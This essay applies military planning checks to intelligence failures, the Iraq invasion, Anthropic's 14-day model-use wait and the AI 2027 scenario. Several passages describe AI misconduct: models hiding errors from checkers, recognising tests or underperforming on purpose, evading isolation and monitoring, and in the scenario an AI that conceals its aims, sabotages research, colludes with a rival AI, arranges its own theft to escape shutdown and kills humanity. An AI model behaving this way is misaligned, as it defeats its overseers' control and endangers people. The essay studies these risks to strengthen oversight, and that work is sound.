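Davis repeats a CIA supervisor's explanation of how analysts missed the attack. They had decided not to panic until they saw X, but when X happened they waited for Y, and then for Z. The supervisor said, "By the time we saw 'Z,' the war was under way." The analysts had signposts but had not committed to doing anything when one appeared.

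The new Israeli unit could challenge its own service's assessments and send its papers to senior commanders. It existed to prevent the kind of surprise that came on October 7, 2023, when attackers led by Hamas crossed from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

The army published the main findings of its own investigation in February 2025. It concluded that for years its officers had wrongly believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. According to the Associated Press, officers had expected a ground attack at no more than eight points on the border, even in the worst case, but Hamas had planned more than 60 routes.

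Israeli news organizations have reported that the head of the devil's advocate unit warned in writing, in the weeks before the attack, that Hamas might start a conflict, and that senior officers did not change their assessment. The written warnings apparently remain secret, so it is hard to tell whether the unit foresaw anything like the invasion that took place or only a more general escalation. A warning of general escalation would have been much less useful to an officer deciding how many soldiers to leave on the border over a holiday weekend.

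Another warning is better documented. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 a signals intelligence analyst wrote that a recent Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analyst's work but thought the scenario was imaginary and suggested waiting patiently.

The analyst sincerely believed the warning and had evidence for it, so this case limits what one can conclude from Nemeth's experiments. Sincere dissent may make people think harder, but it doesn't oblige them to act. An official devil's advocate also needs to say how serious each objection is and what evidence would settle it.

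The colonel's answer repeated the analysts' mistake from 1973. He did not say when he would stop waiting or what would change his mind. In both years the error was a false premise, and in 2023 someone had reported that error.

### Turning a finding into a decision

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which Gerber holds up as a model for planners, covers part of this problem. Under the 2015 version, analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives, especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects, and identify indicators that would change their judgments.

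Contrary to Gerber's summary, the directive does not call for analysts to record why they rejected an alternative. It also applies only to what analysts write and doesn't require a general or a minister to respond.

A planning staff therefore needs to make sure that each serious finding gets a written answer, in addition to the owner and deadline that a murder board's record already lists for every open point. The table below shows what such a record might have looked like for the first showstopper at the Rock Drill. The entries are invented, except for the finding and the date of the President's briefing.

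| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The planned force cannot secure the major cities |
| What depends on it | Aid convoys, the 23 ministries and all of ORHA's targets |
| Owner | The head of Central Command |
| Deadline | March 3 |
| Choices | Add troops or police, guard a short list of sites, postpone the invasion, or accept the risk |
| If no answer comes | The question becomes the first item at the President's briefing on March 10 |
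| Answer and reason | Written and signed by the owner |
| Reopen if | Troops cannot stop looting in the first towns they capture |

The owner has to be someone who can change the plan. Garner was responsible for fixing many of the problems found at his meeting, but he commanded no troops and controlled little money. An owner without that power can only pass the warning on, as most of the people in this story did.

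The deadline should fall before the plan becomes too hard to change. By the time Carver called Blackburn, canceling the raid would have meant recalling a force that was about to leave or was already on its way. There also needs to be a rule for what happens if an official doesn't answer by the deadline. If the plan simply continues unchanged, a busy official can reject a finding without reading it. Sending unanswered findings to the official's superior makes ignoring them more work than answering them.

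The written reason matters most when the owner rejects the finding. Laird could have written that the signs were ambiguous, that the prisoners' lives were at risk and that the next moonlit nights were weeks away. A colleague who disagreed would then have known what to argue about. A response such as "We have considered this and remain confident" gives no reason, and the staff should send it back.

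The last line of the table gives the sign that should make planners reconsider a rejection. In Iraq, that sign appeared on April 2, when soldiers at the port of Umm Qasr reported that looters had taken everything useful, including a forklift, and that there were too few troops to stop them. Large-scale looting in Baghdad began about a week later. That was too little time to bring in another division, but probably enough to decide which ministries to guard first.

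All this takes time, so a staff should reserve it for assumptions the plan depends on and for faults that could stop the operation. If officers have to sign an answer to each of thirty trivial findings, they will soon start signing without thinking.

Records kept for every plan, including the ones that go well, could also give a command figures it can't get from a collection of famous disasters. After a few years, the command could count how many findings its checks produced, how many it acted on, and how often it was right to reject the rest.

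## Applying the techniques to an AI developer's safety plan

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish plans for preventing those models from causing serious harm. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Like a battalion's order, these plans rest on unproven assumptions and need several teams to act in the right sequence, so they can go wrong in much the same ways. AI developers already use parts of the four techniques, mostly under other names.

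### What a safety plan contains

A safety plan usually starts with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The plan then describes the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards the company must have in place by then, such as software that blocks dangerous requests. It also gives certain people authority to delay or stop a model's training or release.

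In planning terms, a threshold is a decision point and a test result is its signpost. The threshold works only if officials can read the signpost, which is harder than it sounds. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company crosses this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

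In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed-up. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of 2 falls in the middle of that range, so honest officials could disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

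The words "or expect" are useful because they let officials act before the measurements are clear. Anthropic relied on this wording on November 10, 2026, when it said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### What developers already do

Google DeepMind wrote down some of its assumptions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper on AI systems that match skilled people at most mental tasks. The paper assumes that today's methods will remain the main route to such systems, that AI abilities will not stop at the human level, and that AI might speed up its own development. It also assumes that progress will be roughly continuous, without large jumps from small increases in computing power and research effort.

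The plan depends on the assumption of continuity. The researchers expected to find flaws in their safety methods by testing them on each new generation of models, which works only if the flaws appear while they are still fairly harmless. A planning staff would want a signpost that this assumption may be failing, such as a model whose test scores beat the forecast by a stated margin.

Some developers and researchers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A careful safety case lists "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is accurate. For example, a developer might argue that a model can't carry out a cyberattack because it failed every test attack. But the testers may have given the model poor tools, or the model may have failed on purpose. Listing such defeaters is much like challenging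 each premise in a key-assumptions check.

METR used a similar list with OpenAI, which answered an "assurance checklist" before releasing GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

#### Outside reviews

The closest thing to a murder board is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion of very low risk.

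METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was more favorable to the August edition. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but objected that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." One of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

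METR could notice the difference only because it had seen both versions. Five outsiders reading the public report for an afternoon would almost certainly have missed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review was part of a larger investigation that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for it.

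#### Drills

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to hold "safety drills", preferably at least once a year, to practice for fast-moving emergencies and to find out whether its responses would withstand the pressures of its business and culture. The April 2025 revision appears to have dropped the promise. Anthropic made a similar commitment in its October 2024 policy to hold exercises in handling incidents, with a pause in training as one of the scenarios. It is unclear whether either company has held such a drill.

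Developers practice some parts of their plans. Anthropic described its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models "as practice" for later obligations. In 2026 a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Both exercises are valuable, but neither had the people who can stop a training run practice stopping one.

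### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan that suits all four techniques. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI laws and describes steps the company is already taking voluntarily. One of his main worries is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. He thinks that a full version, without human intervention or understanding, may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it.

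Three of the voluntary steps concern timing. The wait applies to capabilities research (work to make future models more capable). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model, and misuse classifiers are programs that detect dangerous requests.

| Step | When it ends | What the published commitment leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training | Which models count, when training is over, and who could extend the wait |
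| A delay of at least six weeks before pretraining the next model | January 2027 at the earliest | How much progress on security and alignment is enough |
| A pause in the general release of new frontier models | When the misuse classifiers are good enough | The standard they must meet, and who judges it |

Safety and security teams may use the new model during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and presents the 14-day wait as an experiment.

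Critics doubt that the experiment will gain much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI is six generations from escaping human control and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. Even then, the six waits would add only 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model and got smaller figures. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The estimates concern different milestones, so they don't strictly conflict. Häggström's estimate is also deliberately generous,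 since researchers can keep making progress with older models.

Lifland still welcomes the wait, partly because it gives the company practice in pacing itself. That practice seems the best reason to examine the wait closely, since a rule that fails at 14 days, when little is at stake, would probably fail at 90.

The exercises that follow are proposals, and their dates, test results and answers are invented.

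### Backbrief: what would extend the wait?

In the backbrief, Amodei or Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, should take the commander's part. The heads of the research teams, the head of testing, and the engineer who controls access to new models should do the briefing, because they have to apply the rule.

A short confirmation brief should come first, because people confuse the steps. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay in a model's public release. But the Amodei passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about pretraining the next model, and the pause in releases is a separate step. A manager who made the same mistake might let pretraining begin in December.

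In the backbrief, McCandlish might ask, "It's day 13. What would make you keep the new model away from your researchers for another week?"

The head of a research team says, "Nothing. The rule is 14 days." The head of testing says she would extend the wait if an important test was still running. The access engineer says he would need an instruction but doesn't know who would give it.

Each answer is a fair reading of the plan. Amodei gives the wait two purposes, which are to stop a new model from immediately improving the next one and to give human researchers more time to study the new model (quoted in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026). After 14 days the wait has achieved the first purpose but may not have achieved the second. Amodei has also said that the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026).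 That could mean longer waits for later models, or a longer wait for a model that has just done badly in a test.

McCandlish might then ask, "It's day 3, and a training run for another model keeps crashing. Can your engineers ask the new model to find the bug?" One manager says yes because this is a repair, but another says no because the repaired run will produce a more capable model. The commitment covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so the answer depends on the engineer's aim, which could be both to fix the bug and to produce a more capable model.

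Another of Amodei's steps makes this ambiguity matter more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. These employees may use the new model from the first day, and they know better than anyone which of its findings would interest their former colleagues.

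After hearing these answers, McCandlish could write a clearer statement of intent: "Nobody uses the new model to make a later one more capable until we have finished the agreed tests and understood the results, and never before day 14." This would settle the question about day 13 and help the access engineer decide what to do if something happened that nobody had planned for.

### Drill: stepping through the 14 days

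Suppose a new model finishes training on Wednesday, January 6, 2027, and the company plans to start pretraining the next one on Friday, January 22. The team heads and an outside evaluator walk through the days on a large calendar.

| | Day 0 (Jan. 6) | Day 3 (Jan. 9) | Day 14 (Jan. 20) | Day 16 (Jan. 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access engineers | Block the capabilities researchers | Give testers and safety teams access | Lift the block | No change |
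| Testers | Prepare tests | Start 13 days of tests | Still testing | Report results |
| Safety teams | Use older models | Start using the new model | Using the new model | Using the new model |
| Capabilities researchers | Use older models | Use older models | Start using the new model | Using the new model |
| Pretraining team | Prepares | Prepares | Prepares | Starts the next run |

The base plan already has a conflict, because the engineers lift the block on day 14, two days before the testers report. Both schedules are sensible, since the engineers planned around the 14 days and the testers planned the most thorough tests they could. If the testers got access on day 0, they could report on day 13. That would leave one day to read the results, so the company might also drop the least useful tests.

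#### A bad result on day 10

The group returns to day 10, when a test suggests that the model has been hiding its mistakes from the people who check its work. It is the Saturday of a three-day holiday weekend, and the testers need six more days to find out whether the result is real.

The director asks who hears about it first. The tester calls her manager, who sends a message to McCandlish, who is traveling until Tuesday. The access engineer has set the block to expire automatically on Wednesday, day 14. If nobody does anything, the capabilities researchers will start using the model two days before the retest is finished. The fix is to keep the block in place until a named person removes it, so that a missed message lengthens the wait rather than shortening it.

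The safety teams have a harder problem because they have already used the model for a week, perhaps to write software for monitoring other models. If it hides its mistakes, someone has to recheck all that work. The exception for safety research makes sense, but it depends on the model being trustworthy in the same way that the testers are still examining.

The pretraining team also has to decide whether to begin on January 22. It could start then without help from the new model, and the wait would still serve its purpose. But if the fault came from the way the company trained the model, the next run might reproduce it. The drill therefore shows that after a bad result, the company has to decide whether to extend the wait and whether to postpone pretraining. The published plan doesn't make clear whether the same person makes both decisions.

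#### A rival's release on day 5

In the second replay, a competitor releases a better model on Monday, January 11. The head of a research team asks to use the new model immediately on one urgent project. Nine days of the wait remain. Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that means three months, nine days is about a tenth of the gap.

Amodei should answer this request himself, because a deputy playing his part could only guess at his answer. He might refuse, grant one exemption, or end the experiment. Ending it would arguably break no promise, since he called it an experiment, but outsiders might not learn of it for months. The group could agree that the outside evaluators must hear of any exemption within a day.

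The most useful replay combines the two events. By the time the ambiguous test result arrives on day 10, the executives have spent five days hearing about lost customers. The test result is the same as in the first replay, but they may now be quicker to believe it is a mistake.

### Assumptions check: six premises

Premises about AI systems can fail quickly. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another although they were supposedly isolated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor, which weakens the premise that developers can monitor them.

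Ordinary oversights matter too. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that no one there had noticed a gap in its misuse classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Testing has also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

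A check of the 14-day wait might produce this list:

| Premise | Evidence | Signpost | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can tell capabilities research from other work | Weak, since many tasks serve both | Evaluators and managers disagree about more than five of 50 sampled tasks | Allow only uses on a written list |
| Fourteen days is enough to find a serious fault | Weak, given the eleven-month gap | Staff find a serious fault after day 14 | Wait until the agreed tests are finished |
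| Tests show what the model can and will do | Weakening, as Kinniment and colleagues found | The model gets nearly full marks, so the test no longer shows its limits | Treat the result as "unknown" and write harder tests |
| Staff can confine the model and see what it does | Weakened by the findings of August and December | The model reaches something it should not | Withdraw access, including from safety teams |
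| Holding back the newest model slows progress | Plausible, but older models stay in use | Research goes just as fast during the wait as after it | Lengthen the wait, or limit computing power for research |
| Anthropic will keep the wait when it becomes costly | None yet | Somebody asks for an exemption | A named official answers in writing and tells the evaluators |

The signpost for slower progress is the weakest in the table. METR had a year of benchmark scores and still could not measure the rate of progress precisely, so nobody is likely to measure it over two weeks. Evaluators could instead ask researchers which experiments they put off until the wait ended. If they put off none, the wait probably did little to slow progress.

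Several of these premises could fail together. A model that recognizes tests and behaves well in them would make the results misleading, hide its faults for longer than 14 days, and perhaps leave its monitors nothing to detect. Anthropic therefore shouldn't count the tests, the wait and the monitoring as three separate protections against such a model.

The company could check one premise immediately against its own records. For each of its last few frontier models, it could work out when a 14-day wait would have ended and list the serious faults that staff found after that date. If staff found most of those faults in the third month, a two-week wait gives researchers very little of the time they need.

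### Murder board: who sits and what they see

Anthropic has already let outside evaluators into the company. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as organizations with "employee-like access" to its models. One or two people from these organizations should sit on the board, because they know where to look. The other members could be a computer security specialist, a safety engineer from aviation or nuclear power, and someone who has run large training projects but no longer works for a competitor. The chair should come from outside the company and have no financial interest in it.

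The board also needs a sincere critic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that one former employee who resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its offices. Someone with those views would not need to pretend to disagree with the company. To avoid a polemic like the one Pipes's team wrote about Soviet objectives, the company could give the board a narrow question, such as "Could this model contribute to its successor before we understand it?"

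The members should see the private version of the risk report, the record of who used the new model during the wait and for what, every test result (including unfinished and failed tests), and the minutes of meetings where anyone objected. They probably don't need the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) or the details of how the company trains its models. METR reached its conclusions from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

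Outside reviewers may also face limits on what they can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, but they could freely state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a lighter review a few weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it redacted nothing.

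A reasonable rule for the board would let the company remove technical details from the published record but not the verdict, the list of open questions or the fact that it had removed something. Readers would still have to trust the board members about the missing evidence, but they would know which conclusions depended on it.

### Where the transfer is weak

Military trainers have watched thousands of rehearsals and usually learn within a day or two how the battle went. Anthropic, by contrast, announced its first wait on November 30, 2026, and the rule will apply only when it trains a model that advances the frontier. If nothing goes wrong after the first few waits, nobody will know whether the waits helped. It may also be hard to tell whether a delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was just the normal interval between two training runs, which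 the company would spend on other work anyway.

Secrecy is also harder to relax than in most military planning. Anthropic said that its redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and a published list of a plan's weak points could help thieves as well as critics. These are good reasons for secrecy, but they also let a company hide its mistakes. Amodei has acknowledged part of the problem, writing of the company's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

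Commercial pressure makes it harder to act on a finding. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The executives who would have to extend a delay now answer to shareholders for what it costs. So far the shareholders haven't objected, and Nolan reports that the share price rose about 7 percent after the delay was announced. But investors may have judged that a six-week delay would cost little.

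Competitors could ease the pressure by accepting the same limits. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, on the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. They also argued that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. But neither company can easily verify what the other does, and a drill at one company won't show how the other would behave.

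The greatest difficulty is that a capable model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse on purpose to seem less dangerous. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5 and concluded that it was unlikely. It relied partly on another AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning, and that evidence becomes less useful as models grow harder to monitor. A company that gets a clean result on day 14 has less reason for confidence than a battalion that reads a low river gauge at noon, because the water level doesn't depend on whether anyone is reading the gauge.

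## Applying the techniques to an AI risk scenario

Unlike a safety plan, which tells people what to do, a scenario describes what might happen among actors who have different aims and no common authority. The writer chooses every actor's moves, including the enemy's. A battalion commander changes the plan if an engineer can't open a lane in time. Similarly, a writer who finds that a character can't take the next step has to find another way to the ending or give up that ending.

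A walk-through of an AI risk scenario can show whether each step is possible and whether the person taking it would have a reason to, but it can't show whether the people in the scenario are ready to act, because most of them have never heard of the scenario.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might lose control of its AI. Its models automate coding by March 2027, and by December they are far better than any human at every mental task. A Chinese company, DeepCent, stays a few months behind, helped by a model China stole from OpenBrain. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a suspicious model called Agent-4. In one ending, the company slows down and humans keep control. In the other, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote first and found more plausible,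 the company races on and nearly everyone dies.

Many of the scenario's details are unlikely, as its authors knew. In *50*, a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, co-author Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AIs end up with. He also explained why the team couldn't simply choose the likeliest event each month. If a drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any month, a story written that way will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about 67 percent. An auditor shouldn't reject the story over an unlikely detail unless the ending depends on it.

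AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70 to 90 percent, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Slowing the scenario to that pace from April 2025 onward moves the committee's vote to some time in 2028.

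### The chain as a synchronization matrix

The table sets out the racing ending in six steps, with the original dates.

| | Sept. 2027 | Oct. 2027 | Nov. 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Finds signs of sabotage by Agent-4 | Urges a halt | Writes more memos | Has no influence | Has no influence | Has no influence |
| OpenBrain's leaders | Hesitate | Vote with officials, 6–4, to continue | Deploy Agent-5 | Let Agent-5 run their computers | Accept a joint AI | Follow its advice |
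| US government | Fears losing its lead | Joins the committee | Refuses a pause treaty | Gives Agent-5 military work | Signs a deal with China | Lets factories spread |
| China | Is two months behind | Joins calls for a pause | Offers concessions for a pause | Arms itself with its own AI | Signs the deal | Lets factories spread |
| The AIs | Agent-4 hides its aims | Agent-4 works more cautiously | Agent-4 makes Agent-5 serve it | The two countries' AIs secretly agree | They design a successor, Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 releases bioweapons |

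Five people each take a row, and a director calls out the dates. The author, if present, may answer questions of fact but not defend the story. At each date, the director asks the players what they know, what they want, and whether they could do what they do in the story. The players have to set aside what they know about the ending. The President, for instance, has read that Agent-4 may be dangerous but doesn't know that it is.

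Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, which amounts to filling in the table by columns. A player reads along a row, and can notice when someone behaves in 2028 as though they had forgotten 2027. These are the moves that deserve a question:

| Move | What the actor knows | What the actor wants | Problem to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 lets itself be caught | Staff are testing it | To stay in use | Means: it is a superhuman hacker and guards the network |
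| The committee continues | The evidence is unclear and China is close | To keep the lead and its own power | None |
| Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal | Little about how AI goals work | A successor that protects it | Means: humans have not solved this problem |
| The President refuses the treaty | Most voters favor talks | To beat China and stay popular | Interest: he could bargain from a lead |
| China gives its AI military work | Its own experts fear such AIs | To survive American pressure | Interest: he was frightened of AI months earlier |
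| Both governments accept Consensus-1 | What their AIs tell them | To end the arms race | Means: nobody can check its goals |
| Consensus-1 attacks | Humans are in its way | Land and safety | Means: the attack has to reach almost everyone |

A scenario's ending can hold even when one of its assumptions is marked as doubtful. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that Agent-4 might very plausibly not get caught. In that case there would be no memo and no vote, but OpenBrain would still keep using Agent-4, so the ending would be the same.

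The treaty is a more serious problem. The director might ask, "China is offering more than it ever has, and you're three months ahead. Why not take it?" In the story, OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that there is no point in stopping while they are winning, and he nods. A player who doubts the company could accept the offer, which would break the chain of events in November 2027.

China's row contains the oddest turn. In November its leader, the General Secretary, fears that AIs are misaligned, meaning that they have aims their makers did not intend, but the next year he takes military advice from one. His player has to supply the motive, and a decent one is that the refused treaty left him more afraid of America than of his own AI.

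The other ending has a similar gap, because Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down with little resistance. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Steven Veld, AI Futures Project, 2026) fills this gap with a variant in which Agent-4 foresees the shutdown, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and allies with DeepCent's AI. Replaying the chain from a decision point, as in a ROC drill, can show that the supposedly safe branch has dangers of its own.

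### Load-bearing assumptions and their signposts

The racing ending has at least seven load-bearing assumptions.

| Premise | Evidence so far | Signpost that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| AI soon does most AI research, and progress speeds up sharply | Progress somewhat slower than in the story | The speed-up in coding stops growing |
| One American company has a clear lead | Weak: the gap was 0–2 months in early 2026, not 3–9 | Rivals remain within three months once AI does most research |
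| Staff can't tell what their best model wants | Depends partly on whether it reasons in readable text | The models that automate research still reason in honest English |
| China is close behind and racing | Mixed: it is close, but has not merged its AI projects | The gap grows beyond a year |
| Neither government accepts a slowdown in time | Unsettled | The two countries agree to inspect each other's data centers |
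| Misaligned AIs work together against humans | Untested at this level of ability | Models reliably expose one another in realistic tests |
| Defenses can't stop the final attack | Disputed | Cities install germ sensors and air filters |

The August update provides enough detail to put a number and a date on the first signpost. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes coding at leading companies twice as fast, that the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so a simple extrapolation gives the spring of 2028. The same extrapolation gives a speed-up of about five by June 2027, so a figure still near two at that point would count against the premise.

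The current speed-up is uncertain. The update cites a METR study that found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, and a survey at Anthropic in which the average answer was 4. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore each claim that the signpost supports their view.

The forecasts now describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown. By design, they exclude events like Anthropic's six-week delay, however little time it gains. Anyone who quotes their dates as predictions of what will happen also has to argue that nobody will slow down.

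The authors also concede that their mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In the story, Beijing has by then begun merging its AI companies' work and sending most of its new chips to one site. The update puts Chinese models about four months behind on one combined measure of ability, though the true gap may be larger. China could therefore still be close enough to frighten Washington without the merger, and the vote does not depend on the merger.

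### Buterin's criticism and Kokotajlo's replies

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted most of the story for the sake of argument and disputed its last step. He thought a bioweapon was unlikely to wipe out humanity as cleanly as the story describes. He also found the story inconsistent about what the technology can do, because if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

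Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular attack if someone had a trustworthy AI strong enough to prepare the defenses. In the racing ending, nobody has one, because the best AIs are all misaligned and cooperating, and they would quietly build the defenses badly. He conceded that a real conflict might look more like a messy war, and said the team had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple.

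So the disagreement is largely about the premise of a clear lead. Kokotajlo wrote that he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the rapid progress. Seven months later, his group estimated the gap at two months or less. This gives Buterin's case only limited support, because Kokotajlo also requires at least one of those companies to have a trustworthy AI, and he expects making one to set a company back by more than three months.

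Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, proposed that OpenBrain's staff test their AI by asking both it and human experts for the 50 most promising defenses. If the AI left out an excellent idea, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about which ideas were excellent, so the omission wouldn't convince people who already trusted the AI. Lukas Finnveden objected that a whole company demanding defenses would have real influence. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI. The last step therefore depends on whether the company's leaders trust their AI, as well as on biology.

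Kokotajlo also challenged Buterin to write his own version, with a branching point and an account of how the AIs fail to take over. This is a useful demand to make of critics, but it applies to both sides. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which humanity had more than a few months to make AI safe, but could not make the politics realistic. That is some evidence that such an ending is hard to reach, though five people with similar views may also have missed a way to reach it.

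### What tabletop exercises have found

A tabletop exercise is closer to a wargame than to a rehearsal because the players choose their own moves. It can show whether people playing the President would refuse the treaty, and it may indicate whether people actually in his position would.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It credits them with much of the story's concreteness, but the scenario doesn't tally the exercises' outcomes. Other organizers have since run the group's exercise. According to the listing for one session, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the scenario starts in January 2028 with an AI that can work as a remote employee, and each participant plays a role such as the US government, China or the AI company's safety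 team.

The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Its main lessons are that races between developers are destabilizing, that avoiding catastrophe depends heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with those of their countries. These lessons came from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who have seen far more games than anyone else. But they also ran those games, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk.

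RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions of a scenario in which criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second of two turns, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so governments lost the influence they had through FlowGPT's developer. Participants struggled to say when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis. They also saw that acting against a company the state had funded meant admitting a failure of governance. Officials on OpenBrain's committee would have the same reason to vote for continuing, which makes the 6–4 vote easier to believe.

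None of this yields a probability. If 30 of 43 games had ended in a race, that figure would depend on the rules, who volunteered, and how the facilitators judged unclear moves. A more useful design would give twenty groups the same treaty offer, vary one condition, such as the size of the American lead, and see whether the number of groups accepting changed. The result would still describe only role-players, but it would test one specific step in the scenario.

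### Carlsmith's six premises

People who want a probability often use a list of premises instead of a story. The best-known list is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the chance that each premise would be true by 2070 if all the earlier ones were.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% |
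| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Building a version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building an attractive one that does | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
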